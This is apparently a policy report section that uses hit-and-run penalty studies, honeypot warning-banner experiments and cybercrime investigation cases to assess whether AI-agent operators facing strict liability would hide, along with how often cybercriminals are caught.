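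In January 2015, California began issuing driving licences to undocumented migrants, and it issued more than 600,000 in the first year. The law forbids anyone to use such a licence as grounds for investigating or detaining its holder over immigration status (Denning, *Study Suggests that Licensing Unauthorized Immigrants Improves Traffic Safety*). *Providing driver's licenses to unauthorized immigrants in California improves traffic safety* (Lueders, Hainmueller and Lawrence, 2017) found no effect on the number of accidents, apparently because most of the new licence holders had already been driving. But hit-and-runs fell by 7–10% in areas with many undocumented migrants, relative to areas with few, and there were about 4,000 fewer in 2015 as a result, according to the Immigration Policy Lab's *Authorized to Drive*.

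More California drivers stayed after an accident and paid for the damage because the state removed consequences unrelated to the accident. The state did not reduce what drivers owed for causing it. Denning reports that, by the researchers' estimate, at-fault drivers and their insurers bore an additional $17 million in costs that would otherwise have fallen on the victims.

Amuedo-Dorantes and Dziadula looked for the same effect in fatal crashes from 1990 to 2019. They compared six states with large undocumented populations, four that introduced such licences (California, Illinois, Nevada and New Mexico) and two that did not (Arizona and Texas). The licences reduced the share of fatal crashes that were hit-and-runs by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points from an average of 6%, a drop of 20–23%. Other methods gave drops of up to about half. The overall rate of fatal crashes did not change significantly,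 and the licences had no detectable effect in states with very few undocumented migrants.

The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Undocumented migrants made up roughly one in sixteen of California's population, but for licences to cut fatal hit-and-runs by a fifth, these drivers must have caused at least a fifth of them beforehand. The result also depends heavily on which states are compared. In a simpler version of the analysis, the four states did only 0.1 percentage points better than Arizona and Texas, and nearly all of the estimated effect came from comparing the four with one another, since they introduced licences at different times. The California study is better evidence because it covers many counties and its estimated effect is smaller.

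### Closing the gap between the penalties

In several American states, a drunk driver who killed someone could once expect a lighter sentence for fleeing than for staying. In Texas, the maximum for leaving a fatal crash was ten years, half the maximum for killing someone while driving drunk, according to French and Gumus. (CBS News' *Hit-And-Run Deaths Increase Despite Tougher Punishments* gives the old maximum for leaving as five years.) Texas made the two penalties equal in 2013. Pennsylvania made its minimum sentences for the two crimes equal in 2014 by raising the minimum for a fatal hit-and-run from one year to three.

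In 2014, Florida raised the minimum sentence for a drunk driver who leaves the scene of a fatal crash from two years to four. The change followed the death of Aaron Cohen, a cyclist killed in Miami by a driver who turned himself in 17 hours later. Investigators found evidence that the driver had been drinking, but by then a blood test was no longer reliable. Even under the new law, it is hard to prove that a driver was drunk once the alcohol has worn off.

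Equal penalties also leave a reason to flee, because a driver who flees may never be found. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety could find data on only 47% of the drivers who fled fatal crashes between 2017 and 2023, probably because police never identified many of the others. If staying meant a certain ten years in prison, fleeing carried the same sentence, and police caught 47% of those who fled, the expected sentence for fleeing would be only 4.7 years. Fleeing would have to carry about 21 years to be as bad as staying, or 30 years at Ohio's one-third catch rate. Few legislatures would go that far, and drivers with seconds to decide might not respond to such long sentences anyway.

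CBS News found that hit-and-run deaths in the Dallas–Fort Worth area rose 85%, from 27 in 2012 to 50 in 2017, while fatal crashes of all kinds rose 27%. These figures don't show that the Texas law backfired, because the numbers are small and come from one area, and hit-and-run deaths had been rising nationally since 2010.

From 2017 to 2023, hit-and-runs accounted for 7.4% of road deaths in Texas, 7.3% in Florida and 5.0% in Pennsylvania, compared with 6.3% nationally. Without figures from before the reforms, these shares cannot show whether the new penalties helped. The AAA Foundation notes that few measures against hit-and-runs have been properly evaluated.

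### Drivers and operators

The AI operator most like a hit-and-run driver is an individual who runs an agent carelessly and then learns that it has damaged something. This operator did not intend the harm and, like the driver, can come forward or disappear. The operator may also have other reasons to avoid attention, such as having used the agent against an employer's rules, just as an unlicensed driver fears the police even when someone else caused the crash.

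But a driver can flee without preparation, while an operator usually has to arrange a way to hide their identity in advance. The increase in hit-and-runs after a drunk-driving law is therefore a poor guide to how many operators would hide from the beginning. Operators who did hide would have months to do it well, whereas a driver can do little once a witness has read the number plate.

Heavier penalties could also affect operators more than they affected the Italian drivers, because operators have more time. The drivers may have ignored the penalties because they had only seconds to think, but an operator can look up the penalty, or ask a lawyer, before setting up the agent and again after something goes wrong.

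Evidence also disappears faster in drunk-driving cases. A drunk driver who stays away overnight comes back sober, but an operator's account records stay with the model provider. The operator may also be unable to leave the accident behind as a driver can, because the agent may still be running and the operator may be the only person who knows how to stop it.

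## Experiments on whether warned computer intruders cover their tracks

Hit-and-run records show who drove off, but not what those drivers did afterwards to avoid the police. Researchers who study computer break-ins can watch offenders hide, because the researchers own the computers being broken into.

A honeypot is a computer whose only purpose is to attract attacks so that its owner can study them. From 2011, David Maimon, a criminologist then at the University of Maryland, and several colleagues ran hundreds of honeypots on university networks. Each typically rejected the first 150 to 200 password guesses, to look like a real computer, and then let the intruder in. Software randomly assigned the intruder to a computer that displayed a warning at each login or to one that did not. The intruder could then use the computer freely for 30 days while the researchers recorded what the intruder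 typed. Afterward, the researchers wiped the machine and put it back online.

In these experiments, intruders are chosen at random to see a warning, whereas the hit-and-run laws were not applied at random. If warned intruders behave differently from unwarned ones, and the difference is too large to be luck, the warning caused it.

### Restrictive deterrence

These intruders see the warning only after they have broken in, so it comes too late to prevent the crime, but it can still change what they do next. In 1975, the criminologist Jack Gibbs distinguished absolute deterrence, in which people commit no crime because they fear punishment, from restrictive deterrence, in which they continue but cut back or change their methods to lower the risk (Maimon, *Deterrence in Cyberspace*, 2020).

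Bruce Jacobs, who studied crack dealers in the 1990s, divided restrictive deterrence into two kinds. Some offenders commit fewer crimes because they think they will eventually be caught if they keep offending, while others commit their crimes more carefully. A careful dealer may, for example, grow suspicious of a regular customer who suddenly wants to buy far more than usual. Fewer harmful acts by AI agents would be a benefit of liability, but the objection is that harmful acts would be committed more carefully.

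### Shorter visits, but no fewer

*Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two experiments. The banner warned intruders that unauthorized use could bring disciplinary, civil or criminal penalties, and that evidence of a crime might go to the police. The first experiment recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers, and the second recorded 3,768 on 502 computers.

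The warning shortened intruders' visits but did not make them leave at once or come back less often. In the first experiment, the warned computers had slightly more visits each, about 12 compared with 10, according to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of crime-prevention programmes. That difference could easily be due to chance. The shorter visits are hard to interpret, because an intruder who leaves early may have given up or done the same damage in less time.

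In *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015) studied what intruders did once inside. Their banner was shorter, mentioned no penalty, and stated that the system was "under continuous surveillance" and recorded all activity. Across 660 computers, those with the banner averaged 4.48 intrusions and those without it averaged 4.44, according to START's *A Surveillance Banner on Compromised Computer Systems Reduces Hackers' Active Engagement* (2015).

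Across all first visits, the banner made no significant difference to whether intruders typed any commands. Among those who stayed at least 50 seconds, warned intruders were 8% less likely to type anything. Among those who had typed nothing on the first visit, 38% of warned intruders typed something on the second, compared with 47% of unwarned intruders. Intruders who had already typed commands on the first visit continued despite the banner. The subgroup comparisons are weaker evidence because they select intruders by behavior the banner could have affected, so randomization no longer guarantees that the two groups are alike. Wilson and colleagues claim only "modest support" for restrictive deterrence.

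In *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers*, Testa, Maimon and colleagues (2017) re-examined the 502 computers from 2014 and separated intruders by the kind of account they had taken over. The warning reduced the commands typed by intruders with ordinary accounts. It had no such effect on those with administrator accounts, who made up about three quarters of the sample and could do the most harm because they controlled the whole machine. Holt (2017), in *On the Value of Honeypots to Produce Policy Recommendations*, points out that these intruders were more likely to change file permissions when warned.

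Another experiment, on a Chinese university's network, compared three messages. The first was a friendly note from an "over-worked admin" asking the intruder to do no harm. The second was the legal warning from 2014. The third said that the administrators had the intruder's internet address, and that anyone who logged out immediately would face no consequences.

In *System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages* (2017), Howell, Maimon and colleagues used this experiment to test whether warnings made intruders more cautious. They checked whether intruders began by looking around, for instance to see who else was logged on. Among intruders who saw no message, 66% did this within their first two commands, compared with 67%, 70% and 68% of those who saw each of the three messages. They made 36 comparisons of this kind and found one significant difference, when about two would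 be expected by chance.

They suggest that some intruders on a Chinese network may not have understood the English messages. But *The Restrictive Deterrent Effect of Warning Messages* (Jones, 2014) found from the same data that the friendly note reduced the number of commands, while neither threat made a significant difference. Evidently, enough intruders could read English for the note to have an effect.

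### Erasing traces

The most direct test of concealment is *Predictably Deterrable?* (Maimon, Testa and colleagues, 2019), which examines whether signs of surveillance make intruders more likely to delete the evidence of their visit. Its main part reuses the data from Wilson and colleagues' experiment, in which some computers displayed the surveillance banner, some ran monitoring software that an intruder might notice, some had both and some had neither. Computers with both gave the clearest sign that someone was watching.

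A set of slides by Maimon covers 190 of these computers and gives the share on which intruders erased something at least once.

| What intruders did | Neither | Software only | Banner only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted files | 55% | 44% | 72% | 74% |
| Cleared the list of typed commands | 25% | 11% | 30% | 26% |
| Deleted that list | 23% | 12% | 15% | 35% |
| Any of these | 57% | 51% | 72% | 78% |

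Intruders erased something on 78% of the computers with both signs of surveillance, compared with 57% of those with neither. That is an increase of a little over a third. Maimon describes it as 2.67 times more likely, which is the ratio of the odds. If the 190 computers were divided about equally among the four groups, each group had 47 or 48, and the difference is about ten computers. The margin of error on the 21-point gap would then be about 18 points either way.

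Intruders also often hid their activity without any prompting, deleting something on more than half of the computers that showed no sign of surveillance.

It is less certain that the extra deletions were attempts to hide. Most of the increase comes from deleting files, which an intruder may do for many reasons. Clearing the list of typed commands, which has a more obvious purpose, hardly changed (25% and 26%). Deleting the list became more common on computers with both signs but less common on those with the banner alone. Erasing also did not increase consistently with surveillance, since intruders erased less on computers with only the monitoring software than on those with neither sign.

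The 190 computers are also only part of the sample. Maimon divides the computers into groups of 268 and 190 without explaining why, and reports no significant difference between computers with and without a banner, apparently for the larger group. If the effect appears only in the group of 190, it deserves less confidence than if it appeared in both.

The other part of the 2019 study is more relevant to penalties. It uses a trial in China in which intruders saw clear signs that a legitimate user had detected them. They were less likely to erase their traces when no threat of punishment followed. This suggests that intruders cover their tracks because they fear punishment, and that detection alone is not enough to make them do so. However, the abstract doesn't give the size of the effect, and the American result fits this explanation poorly, because intruders there still seem to have erased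 more even though the banner never mentioned punishment.

The result of an experiment in Israel is closer to the Chinese one. *Who Are You?* (Smith 2017) describes 249 honeypots that recorded 60,449 intrusions. In half of the intrusions, the intruder was shown a series of messages that asked who they were, displayed their internet address and demanded that they disconnect. The messages did not mention punishment. Intruders deleted files in 0.9% of the intrusions with messages and 0.8% of those without, not a significant difference.

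The messages do not appear to have made intruders switch to new internet addresses. Switching should have increased the number of addresses that appeared only once on the warned computers, but Smith counted 198 there and 200 on the others. Warned intruders apparently looked up the record of earlier commands much more often, in 8.3% of visits compared with 0.3%. But the 8.3% is hard to reconcile with Smith's report that no command appeared more than 200 times, because 8.3% of the warned visits would be about 2,500.

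*Lessons Learned from SunDEW* (2020), another group's study of decoys hidden inside a web application, found a clearer change. Attackers who knew about the decoys avoided automated attacks and took time to understand the application first. This knowledge helped them evade the decoys, but it also led them to restrict what they did.

### Why the Justice Department rates warnings "ineffective"

CrimeSolutions rates warning banners "Ineffective" based on the 2014, 2015 and 2017 studies. Across these studies, warned intruders were no more likely to leave immediately, no less likely to return, and no less likely overall to type commands or change files. The only significant benefit was that they stayed for slightly less time. The rating is somewhat credible because the studies were randomized, although the 2014 and 2017 papers share data.

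The rating is about whether banners stop intruders, and its sources do not include the study of erased traces. The rating could therefore be correct even if banners increase concealment. Victims would then suffer as many break-ins as before and have less evidence about them, which is close to what opponents of strict liability predict. The shorter visits suggest the outcome may be less bad than that, but nobody has measured whether they reduced the damage.

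### Threats that did keep intruders away

Some signals also reduced the number of intrusions. Another experiment in Maimon's slides varied who else appeared to be logged on to 251 honeypots. Those with nobody else logged on averaged 18.5 intrusions each, those with one ordinary user averaged 23.8, and those with an administrator averaged 4.3. *Surveillance in Cyberspace*, a University of Maryland thesis on the same question, also found that an administrator's presence made intrusions shorter and less frequent.

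Intrusions fell by about three quarters, far more than with any written warning. The intruders may have feared losing the computer more than going to prison, since an administrator can remove an intruder within seconds. They may also have moved on to easier targets.

For *Restrictive deterrence and the scope of hackers' reoffending* (2021), Maimon, Howell and Burruss found self-described hackers on Facebook who vandalized websites, and sent a random selection of them news of police action against such attacks. Private messages reduced the share of hackers who attacked again, as well as the number and severity of attacks. Similar news on the hackers' public Facebook pages had no effect. A private message may have worked better because it showed the hacker that somebody had found them. However, hackers who continued under a new name would presumably have looked as if they had stopped.

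### From a banner to a liability law

Many of the intruders were probably programs, which do not read warning banners. Intruders typed nothing in 55% of visits in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, and in 69% on the Chinese network. In Israel, the 60,449 visits came from only 1,429 internet addresses, an average of 42 each. Visits by programs make any effect on people harder to detect. For example, if software made 60% of visits and a warning kept away a fifth of the human visitors, total visits would fall by only 8%, which an experiment could easily miss. An AI agent that broke into a computer could read the banner, but the operator, who would be liable, might never see it.

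Honeypots also provide poor evidence about the most capable offenders because, as Maimon acknowledges, skilled hackers can recognize a honeypot. One person may break into several honeypots and see different messages, so the researchers can count computers and visits but not people.

None of the experiments varied the severity of punishment. A banner that announces surveillance raises the intruder's perceived chance of getting caught (Becker's p) but doesn't change the penalty (S). The Italian drivers responded to darkness but not detectably to heavier sentences, which suggests that people may respond differently to the two, so the effect of a banner may not be evidence about the effect of penalties. For severity, Maimon's review relies mainly on surveys of students. In one, Skinner and Fream (1997) found that beliefs about how severe the punishment would be were related to breaking into computers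 but not to other offences such as piracy.

Unlike an operator, someone who has broken into a computer also cannot make their conduct lawful by being more careful. They can only leave, hide or carry on, so the honeypot experiments cannot show whether operators would hide rather than take more care.

Erasing traces on one machine does not make a person anonymous. Maimon and colleagues could count the deletions because their own software had recorded what the intruders typed, and that record survived even when an intruder wiped the honeypot's command list.

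## How investigators identify offenders who hide online

Outside a honeypot, nobody records every command an intruder types, so investigators have to work out what happened using information from the companies and people the offender dealt with. They usually start with something the offender had to reveal, such as a username, a place to send money or an internet address (the number that identifies a connection to the internet). Then they look for somebody who can link it to a name.

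The case against Kai West involves most of the usual methods. The FBI accuses West, a British man, of being IntelBroker, who sold stolen data on a hackers' forum and cost victims at least $25 million. An FBI agent set out the evidence in the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Kai West*, a February 2025 complaint. It was written to obtain an arrest warrant, so it contains allegations, not a court's findings. French authorities arrested West that month, according to TechRepublic's *British Hacker ‘IntelBroker’ Charged in $25M Cybercrime Case, US Seeks Extradition*.

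### Records that companies keep

Email providers, hosting companies and phone companies log who opened an account and which internet addresses later used it. In the United States, investigators need stronger grounds to get more private information. A subpoena is enough for a customer's name and payment details. Investigators need a court order for more detailed logs, and to get one they have to give specific facts showing that the logs matter to an investigation. They generally need a search warrant to read someone's emails.

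In the IntelBroker case, the victims traced a break-in that ended on 6 January 2023 to two internet addresses. The FBI obtained a court order for Microsoft's records, which showed that someone had used the same two addresses to log in to a Microsoft account between 6 and 8 January. The FBI says West used the email address on that account for personal matters, including letters from a university about housing.

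But an internet address identifies a connection, which several people may share. In December 2023, somebody opened an account on X in IntelBroker's name through a VPN, a service that passes its customers' traffic through its own servers. Over about six months, somebody opened West's email from the same VPN address about 22 times. This match is weaker than the first, because many customers of a VPN can appear under one address. Companies also delete old logs, and those abroad may take months to answer a request or may ignore it.

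When a life is at risk, companies may give police customer data without waiting for a court, and criminals can exploit this by posing as police. In *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial*, Krebs (2026) describes a hacker who sold fake emergency requests sent from hijacked police email accounts, and identifies the seller as Thalha Jubair, a Londoner who was 15 at the time. A company that readily answers police requests may therefore also reveal its customers' identities to impostors.

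### Payments

Bitcoin's public ledger, the blockchain, permanently records every payment between numbered addresses, but not who owns the addresses. Exchanges, which trade cryptocurrency for ordinary money, often know the owners' identities because American law requires them to run anti-money-laundering checks. Investigators therefore trace payments forwards or backwards from a known address until they reach an exchange, then ask it for the customer's identity documents.

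IntelBroker normally asked for Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to be harder to trace. In January 2023, an undercover officer offered to pay $250 in Bitcoin instead, and IntelBroker agreed. Anybody could get the access key included in the purchase by registering with the victim's website, but the payment let the FBI identify one of IntelBroker's Bitcoin wallets.

The wallet's first deposit, worth about $7, came in October 2022 from a second wallet. Someone had used an account at Ramp, an online financial company, to create that second wallet the same day. The Ramp account was also opened that day and was registered with West's provisional driving licence. The same licence led to an account at the exchange Coinbase, opened in May 2020 under the name "Kyle Northern".

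Tracing can also work when the offender uses false names at some exchanges. In 2016, a hacker stole 119,754 bitcoin, then worth $71 million, from the exchange Bitfinex. The Justice Department's *Statement of Facts* describes how Ilya Lichtenstein and Heather Morgan moved part of the money through the illegal market AlphaBay to eight accounts at an American exchange, opened in the names of people who had nothing to do with the theft. The exchange asked the owners of seven of the accounts to prove who they were. Nobody replied, so it froze those accounts, which held $186,000.

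But some money had already left those accounts, and agents traced it to an account at another exchange. Lichtenstein had opened that account in 2015 with a driving licence and a selfie, and had used it to buy gold, which was sent to his home.

A payment on the ledger shows that money moved but not why. On the day IntelBroker's wallet received its $7, the whole sum went to an exchange account belonging to someone in another European country. The FBI considered whether that person was IntelBroker but ruled this out because of its other evidence against West. If agents had stopped at the first person they identified, they might have accused the wrong one.

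### Seized servers and services that police run

Investigators can learn much more from a seized server than from its host's records. In July 2024, American officials seized a server that they say belonged to Jubair, by then a leading member of Scattered Spider, a group of hackers who extorted money from large companies. According to The Record's *DOJ*, a news report on the American charges, somebody had used a cryptocurrency wallet on the server to buy gift cards. A food-delivery company's records showed that somebody had used two of the cards to pay for a delivery to Jubair's apartment complex. Somebody had spent other cards on gaming accounts, and these led investigators to an account in Jubair's name.

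A seizure also alerts the owner. Officials took about $36 million in cryptocurrency from the server, but Jubair moved another $8.4 million away during the seizure, according to the Justice Department's *United Kingdom National Charged in Connection with Multiple Cyber Attacks*. Encryption can delay investigators further. Agents had a search warrant for Lichtenstein's online storage, but had to decrypt a file there to reach most of the stolen bitcoin. They decrypted it on 31 January 2022 and found the keys to some 2,000 Bitcoin addresses. The government took 94,636 bitcoin, nearly four fifths of what the hacker had stolen.

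Police can also run a service themselves and wait for offenders to use it. The FBI secretly ran ANOM, which sold encrypted phones to criminals, until June 2021. An informant who was developing the phones had offered them to the FBI in the hope of a lighter sentence. The system gave police a readable copy of every message, about 27 million from some 12,000 phones. Users trusted the phones, so they discussed drug shipments and sent photographs, which often allowed police to identify them. This method takes years to set up and reaches only the people who choose that service.

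### Arrested associates

Jubair's conviction in Britain depended partly on evidence from the laptop of another hacker, Owen Flowers. Between 31 August and 3 September 2024, the two men broke into the systems of Transport for London, which runs the capital's public transport. The attack cost £29 million. Police arrested Flowers on 6 September, during another attack, on two American healthcare companies. His laptop contained videos he had recorded of Jubair inside the transport network during the break-in, according to the National Crime Agency (NCA), which investigates serious crime in Britain.

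Those videos apparently were not enough to identify Jubair. British prosecutors had to obtain evidence from colleagues overseas to link Jubair to the attack, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Cyberhackers who targeted TfL jailed for more than five years each*. In September 2025, police arrested Jubair over the attack, a year after they first arrested Flowers. Both pleaded guilty in June 2026.

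The videos were useful whether or not Flowers cooperated. An associate who cooperates may be less reliable, because informants often want money or a shorter sentence. Companies can have similar motives. Bitfinex offered a reward of up to 5% of any property recovered, and the *Statement of Facts* acknowledges that companies that gave the government information might hope to collect it.

This approach cannot identify someone who works alone. If AI agents can do what accomplices used to do, an offender will have fewer people who might inform on them or be arrested with incriminating videos.

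### Names and habits

People often reuse names and habits across identities. The IntelBroker complaint describes three occasions when somebody watched a YouTube video while logged in to West's email account, and IntelBroker posted the same video on the forum about a minute later. The name on the Coinbase account, "Kyle Northern", also appeared in an email address that had sent West's account a photograph of the driving licence.

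Habits are weak evidence by themselves, because people share interests and can imitate each other. The complaint also lists only the matches, not how many videos IntelBroker posted that West's account had not played shortly before. Some evidence even suggests that IntelBroker is someone else. In one online interview, a person claiming to be IntelBroker appeared to speak Serbian and Russian but not much English, while the FBI thinks West speaks fluent English. If the FBI has the right man, the interviewee was either an impostor or putting on an act.

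Investigators combine clues to reduce the risk of a coincidental match. Suppose 100,000 people could have run an account. A clue that fits one innocent person in a thousand leaves about 100 innocent candidates. With a second, unrelated clue that is equally selective, there is about a 10% chance that at least one innocent person fits both. But if the second clue follows from the first, it rules out nobody. For example, two accounts opened with the same driving licence are not independent evidence that its owner committed a crime.

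In West's case, the payment trail and the attack addresses are separate clues, but both lead to the same email account. If somebody else controlled that account, or had stolen West's identity to open the other accounts, much of the evidence would wrongly implicate West. The FBI therefore put much effort into showing who used the email account.

### Years without a mistake

Offenders have to avoid mistakes for as long as they are active, and they cannot take back what they have revealed. By February 2025, IntelBroker had started about 335 discussions on the forum and written about 2,126 replies. If each of those 2,461 posts carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of an identifying mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 91%. At one in ten thousand, it would be 22%. The per-post probabilities are invented, but they illustrate how the risk grows the longer even a careful offender stays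 active.

Investigators can also return to old records when they learn something new. West allegedly opened the Coinbase account more than two years before the first crime in the complaint, when there was no investigation to hide from. The Bitfinex thieves were moving money in early 2017, and five years later agents could still trace those payments on the ledger, with the help of files they had since decrypted.

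One mistake can link an offender to many acts committed under the same identity. The FBI attributes 158 offers of stolen data to West, partly because of a $250 sale. Operators who run many AI agents under one false identity would take the same risk.

The investigator's advantage depends on whether somebody kept the records and whether an agency will pay for the work. Five and a half years passed between the Bitfinex theft and the arrests. Lichtenstein and Morgan pleaded guilty in August 2023 (IRS, *Bitfinex hacker and wife plead guilty to money laundering conspiracy*, 2023) and were sentenced in November 2024 to five years and 18 months respectively (TRM Labs, *Ilya Lichtenstein and Heather "Razzlekhan" Morgan Sentenced In The Bitfinex Case*, 2024). The NCA and its partners spent nearly two years investigating the attack on Transport for London. Police in Britain, the Netherlands, Romania,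 Canada and Australia helped the FBI with the American case against Jubair.

No police force would do all this because an AI agent had deleted a small company's files. The victim usually has to rely on the simplest method, asking a company for its customer's details. This may well identify a careless operator who used an ordinary account, but it will often fail if the operator took some trouble to hide.

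Successful cases show how investigators identify offenders, but not how likely they are to identify any given one. Court papers describe the mistakes of people who got caught, and leave out people who never made such mistakes or whose mistakes nobody noticed. One arrest therefore cannot show that "no cybercriminal is beyond our reach", as an FBI official declared when prosecutors charged Jubair.

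### From a name to a conviction

Investigators may know who committed a crime before they can prove it in court. Adam Meyers, of the security company CrowdStrike, told CyberScoop that officials had known who Jubair was a year before the American charges of September 2025 but "needed a way to be able to make a case". The delay left time for further attacks. American officials had seized the server in July 2024, and the attack on Transport for London began within two months. In January 2025, prosecutors allege, Jubair and others got into a federal judge's email and searched it for subpoenas about themselves.

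Investigators have to link the harm to a computer or account, then link that to a person, and then prove whatever the offence requires about the person's state of mind. In the London case, police proved that Flowers had connected to the remote server from which the attack came. The hackers' Telegram messages, in which they joked about the possible consequences, helped to prove that both took part. The messages were also relevant to recklessness, which the offence required the prosecution to prove.

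The amount of proof needed depends on what the authorities, or a victim, want to do.

| Action | What has to be shown |
|---|---|
| British sanctions on a person | Reasonable grounds to suspect involvement in the conduct |
| US search or arrest warrant | Probable cause, a fair probability based on facts |
| Criminal charge in England | A realistic prospect of conviction, and that prosecution is in the public interest |
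| Damages in a civil court | That the claim is more likely true than not |
| Criminal conviction | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt |

Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to find the operator, and they cannot search homes or make undercover purchases. In the United States, they can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court for a subpoena to whichever company holds the operator's customer records.

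Evidence that supports a warrant may not be admissible at trial. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright notes that warrant applications in American courts do not have to meet the *Daubert* test for expert evidence, under which a judge examines whether the expert's method is reliable. The main dispute over payment tracing concerned its use as trial evidence. It arose in the prosecution of Roman Sterlingov for running Bitcoin Fog, a service that mixed customers' bitcoin to obscure where it came from.

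### Mistakes and secret methods

Tracing companies group Bitcoin addresses that appear to have the same owner. For instance, if a single payment draws on several addresses, one person probably controls them all. This inference can be wrong because some services combine payments from strangers, and a wrong grouping could connect an innocent person to a crime.

Prosecutors in the Bitcoin Fog case relied on software from the tracing company Chainalysis. Fortune (2024) reported that Jonelle Still, an expert for the defence, called the software's attributions "unverifiable" and pointed out that no standards body oversees such companies. Still worked for a rival, CipherTrace, and so had both relevant expertise and a commercial interest in the criticism. The judge held hearings on the software and admitted the evidence (Money Laundering News, 2024). A jury convicted the defendant, Sterlingov, who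 was sentenced to twelve and a half years in prison (L33tz and Baydakova). In 2026, an appeals court upheld the conviction and found the forensic evidence reliable enough (Law360, *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*).

Those rulings mean that the evidence was good enough for a jury to hear alongside everything else in the case, but they do not give an error rate for the software. Defendants also have difficulty looking for errors. According to a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, the court saw a "cat-and-mouse game" in which each disclosure about tracing methods helps people evade them, and it was wary of giving Sterlingov personal access to the details. That fear is reasonable, but a defendant who cannot examine the method has to rely on someone else to have checked it.

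Mass interception raises the same problem on a larger scale. In 2020, French police collected messages from users of EncroChat, an encrypted phone network with about 60,000 customers, by putting software on their phones. Police normally need some reason to suspect a person before reading that person's messages, but here they read the messages to find out whom to suspect. They believed that most of the customers were criminals, but they may also have read the messages of people with a legitimate wish for privacy.

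France treated the technique as a defence secret, so defendants in other countries could not find out exactly how police had obtained the messages or whether the copies were complete. In April 2024, the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that a criminal court must disregard such evidence if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively and it is likely to weigh heavily in the verdict. With ANOM, the FBI arranged not to review messages from phones inside the United States, but users elsewhere had no such protection.

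The privacy objection would be much stronger against reading everyone's conversations with an ordinary AI service to find a few dangerous operators, because nearly all of the users would be innocent. Asking a company about one account after an incident is far less intrusive and, for most accidents, more useful.

### Suspects in other countries

If a suspect lives in a country that will not extradite them, prosecutors can file charges and wait. They often keep the charges secret at first so that the suspect continues to travel. The complaint against West became public only after the French arrest. Finnish authorities arrested Peter Stokes, an alleged member of Scattered Spider, in April 2026 after Interpol circulated a request. Finland later extradited him to the United States, according to the Justice Department.

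A country may also extradite its own citizens. Kosovo sent its citizen Ardit Kutleshi to the United States to face charges over Rydox, a market for stolen personal data. Kutleshi pleaded guilty in September 2026. Greig's *Rydox cybercriminal marketplace operator pleads guilty following co-conspirator brothers’s deportation* reports that a brother who had also pleaded guilty was sentenced to time served and went back to Kosovo.

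Russia's constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens. In May 2024, Britain, the United States and Australia named Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, as the leader of LockBit, a group that locked victims' files and demanded money to release them. All three imposed sanctions, which froze any assets Khoroshev held within their reach. Sanctions also make it risky for victims to pay a ransom, because the payment may be illegal. American prosecutors published criminal charges, and the US government offered up to $10 million for information leading to an arrest. Such a public accusation makes foreign travel dangerous and may put off business partners, but the accused has no trial at which to contest it.

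Governments can sometimes seize an offender's money before arresting the offender. American officials seized the $36 million from the server about a year before British police first arrested Jubair, and took the Bitfinex bitcoin before they arrested Lichtenstein and Morgan. Seizure works only if officials obtain the keys to a wallet or a company that holds the money obeys their order. An operator whose agent has caused an accident may have no criminal proceeds to seize. If that operator also lives abroad and owns little, the victim may receive nothing even if they know who is responsible.

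## How often cybercriminals are caught, and what enforcement changes

Very few reported cybercrimes lead to an arrest. American police make an arrest in about 3 of every 1,000 malicious cyber incidents, according to the think tank Third Way's *2020 Reader’s Guide to Understanding the US Cyber Enforcement Architecture and Budget* (2020). This is an estimate, because US crime statistics have limited coverage of cybercrime, according to the National Academies' *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (2025). At the time of Third Way's guide, the FBI was receiving a little over 300,000 reports a year. In 2025 it received more than a million, with losses of $20.87 billion, according to TechTarget's *The prosecution gap*. Unless arrests have also more than tripled, the arrest rate has fallen.

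England and Wales have better figures. The table, from the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025*, covers computer misuse, which includes hacking, malicious software and attacks that knock websites offline.

| Computer misuse offences | Year to March 2024 | Year to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 40,832 | 55,576 |
| Sent to a local police force | 3,388 | 2,202 |
| Ending in a charge or summons | 147 | 61 |
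| Charges per 1,000 recorded offences | 3.6 | 1.1 |

In the latest year, police brought a charge for about one in 900 recorded computer misuse offences, or 1.1 per 1,000. The rate was 4.5 per 1,000 for fraud and 63 per 1,000 for violence, theft and other ordinary crimes with a victim, according to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026). The total of 61 charges will probably rise a little as police forces send in late results. The Home Office has postponed the next year's computer misuse figures because police replaced their national reporting system in December 2025.

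Most of these offences never reach an investigator, because a national bureau passes on only the reports with a lead worth following. In the latest year, that was 4% of them. Police forces closed 4,667 computer misuse offences that year, 3,190 of them without identifying a suspect. In another 916, they had a suspect but lacked either the evidence for a charge or the victim's support. For every offence that led to a charge, 15 were closed this way. A victim who sued under strict liability could succeed in some of those 916 cases, because a civil court requires less proof.

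German rates look much higher. In 2024, German police recorded 131,391 cybercrimes committed from inside the country and solved just under a third, according to heise online's *Crime statistics*. But police count a crime as solved once they identify a suspect, even if prosecutors never charge anyone. The total also includes a lot of computer fraud, such as buying goods with someone else's data. It leaves out 201,877 offences committed from abroad, and if police solved none of those, the overall rate was about 13%.

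Police in the German state of Saxony solved 54.8% of cybercrimes in 2021 and 35.7% in 2025, according to Landeskriminalamt Sachsen's *Cybercrime*. Recorded cases rose by a third over those years, while the number solved fell from 1,822 to 1,575.

### Unreported offences and repeat offenders

All these rates leave out unreported crimes. A survey by Bitkom (2026), a trade association, found that only a quarter of German victims go to the police. In England and Wales, victims report about 1 in 14 computer misuse offences, according to Turner, in *ONS*. If that applied to the 55,576 recorded offences, the true total would be nearly 780,000, with one charge for every 13,000 offences. This estimate is very rough, because the 1 in 14 figure comes from a survey of households, while police also record offences against companies.

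The German survey also found that 81% of people want tougher sentences for cybercrime, while more than half do not know whom to contact if they become victims. Courts cannot impose tougher sentences for offences that the police never hear about.

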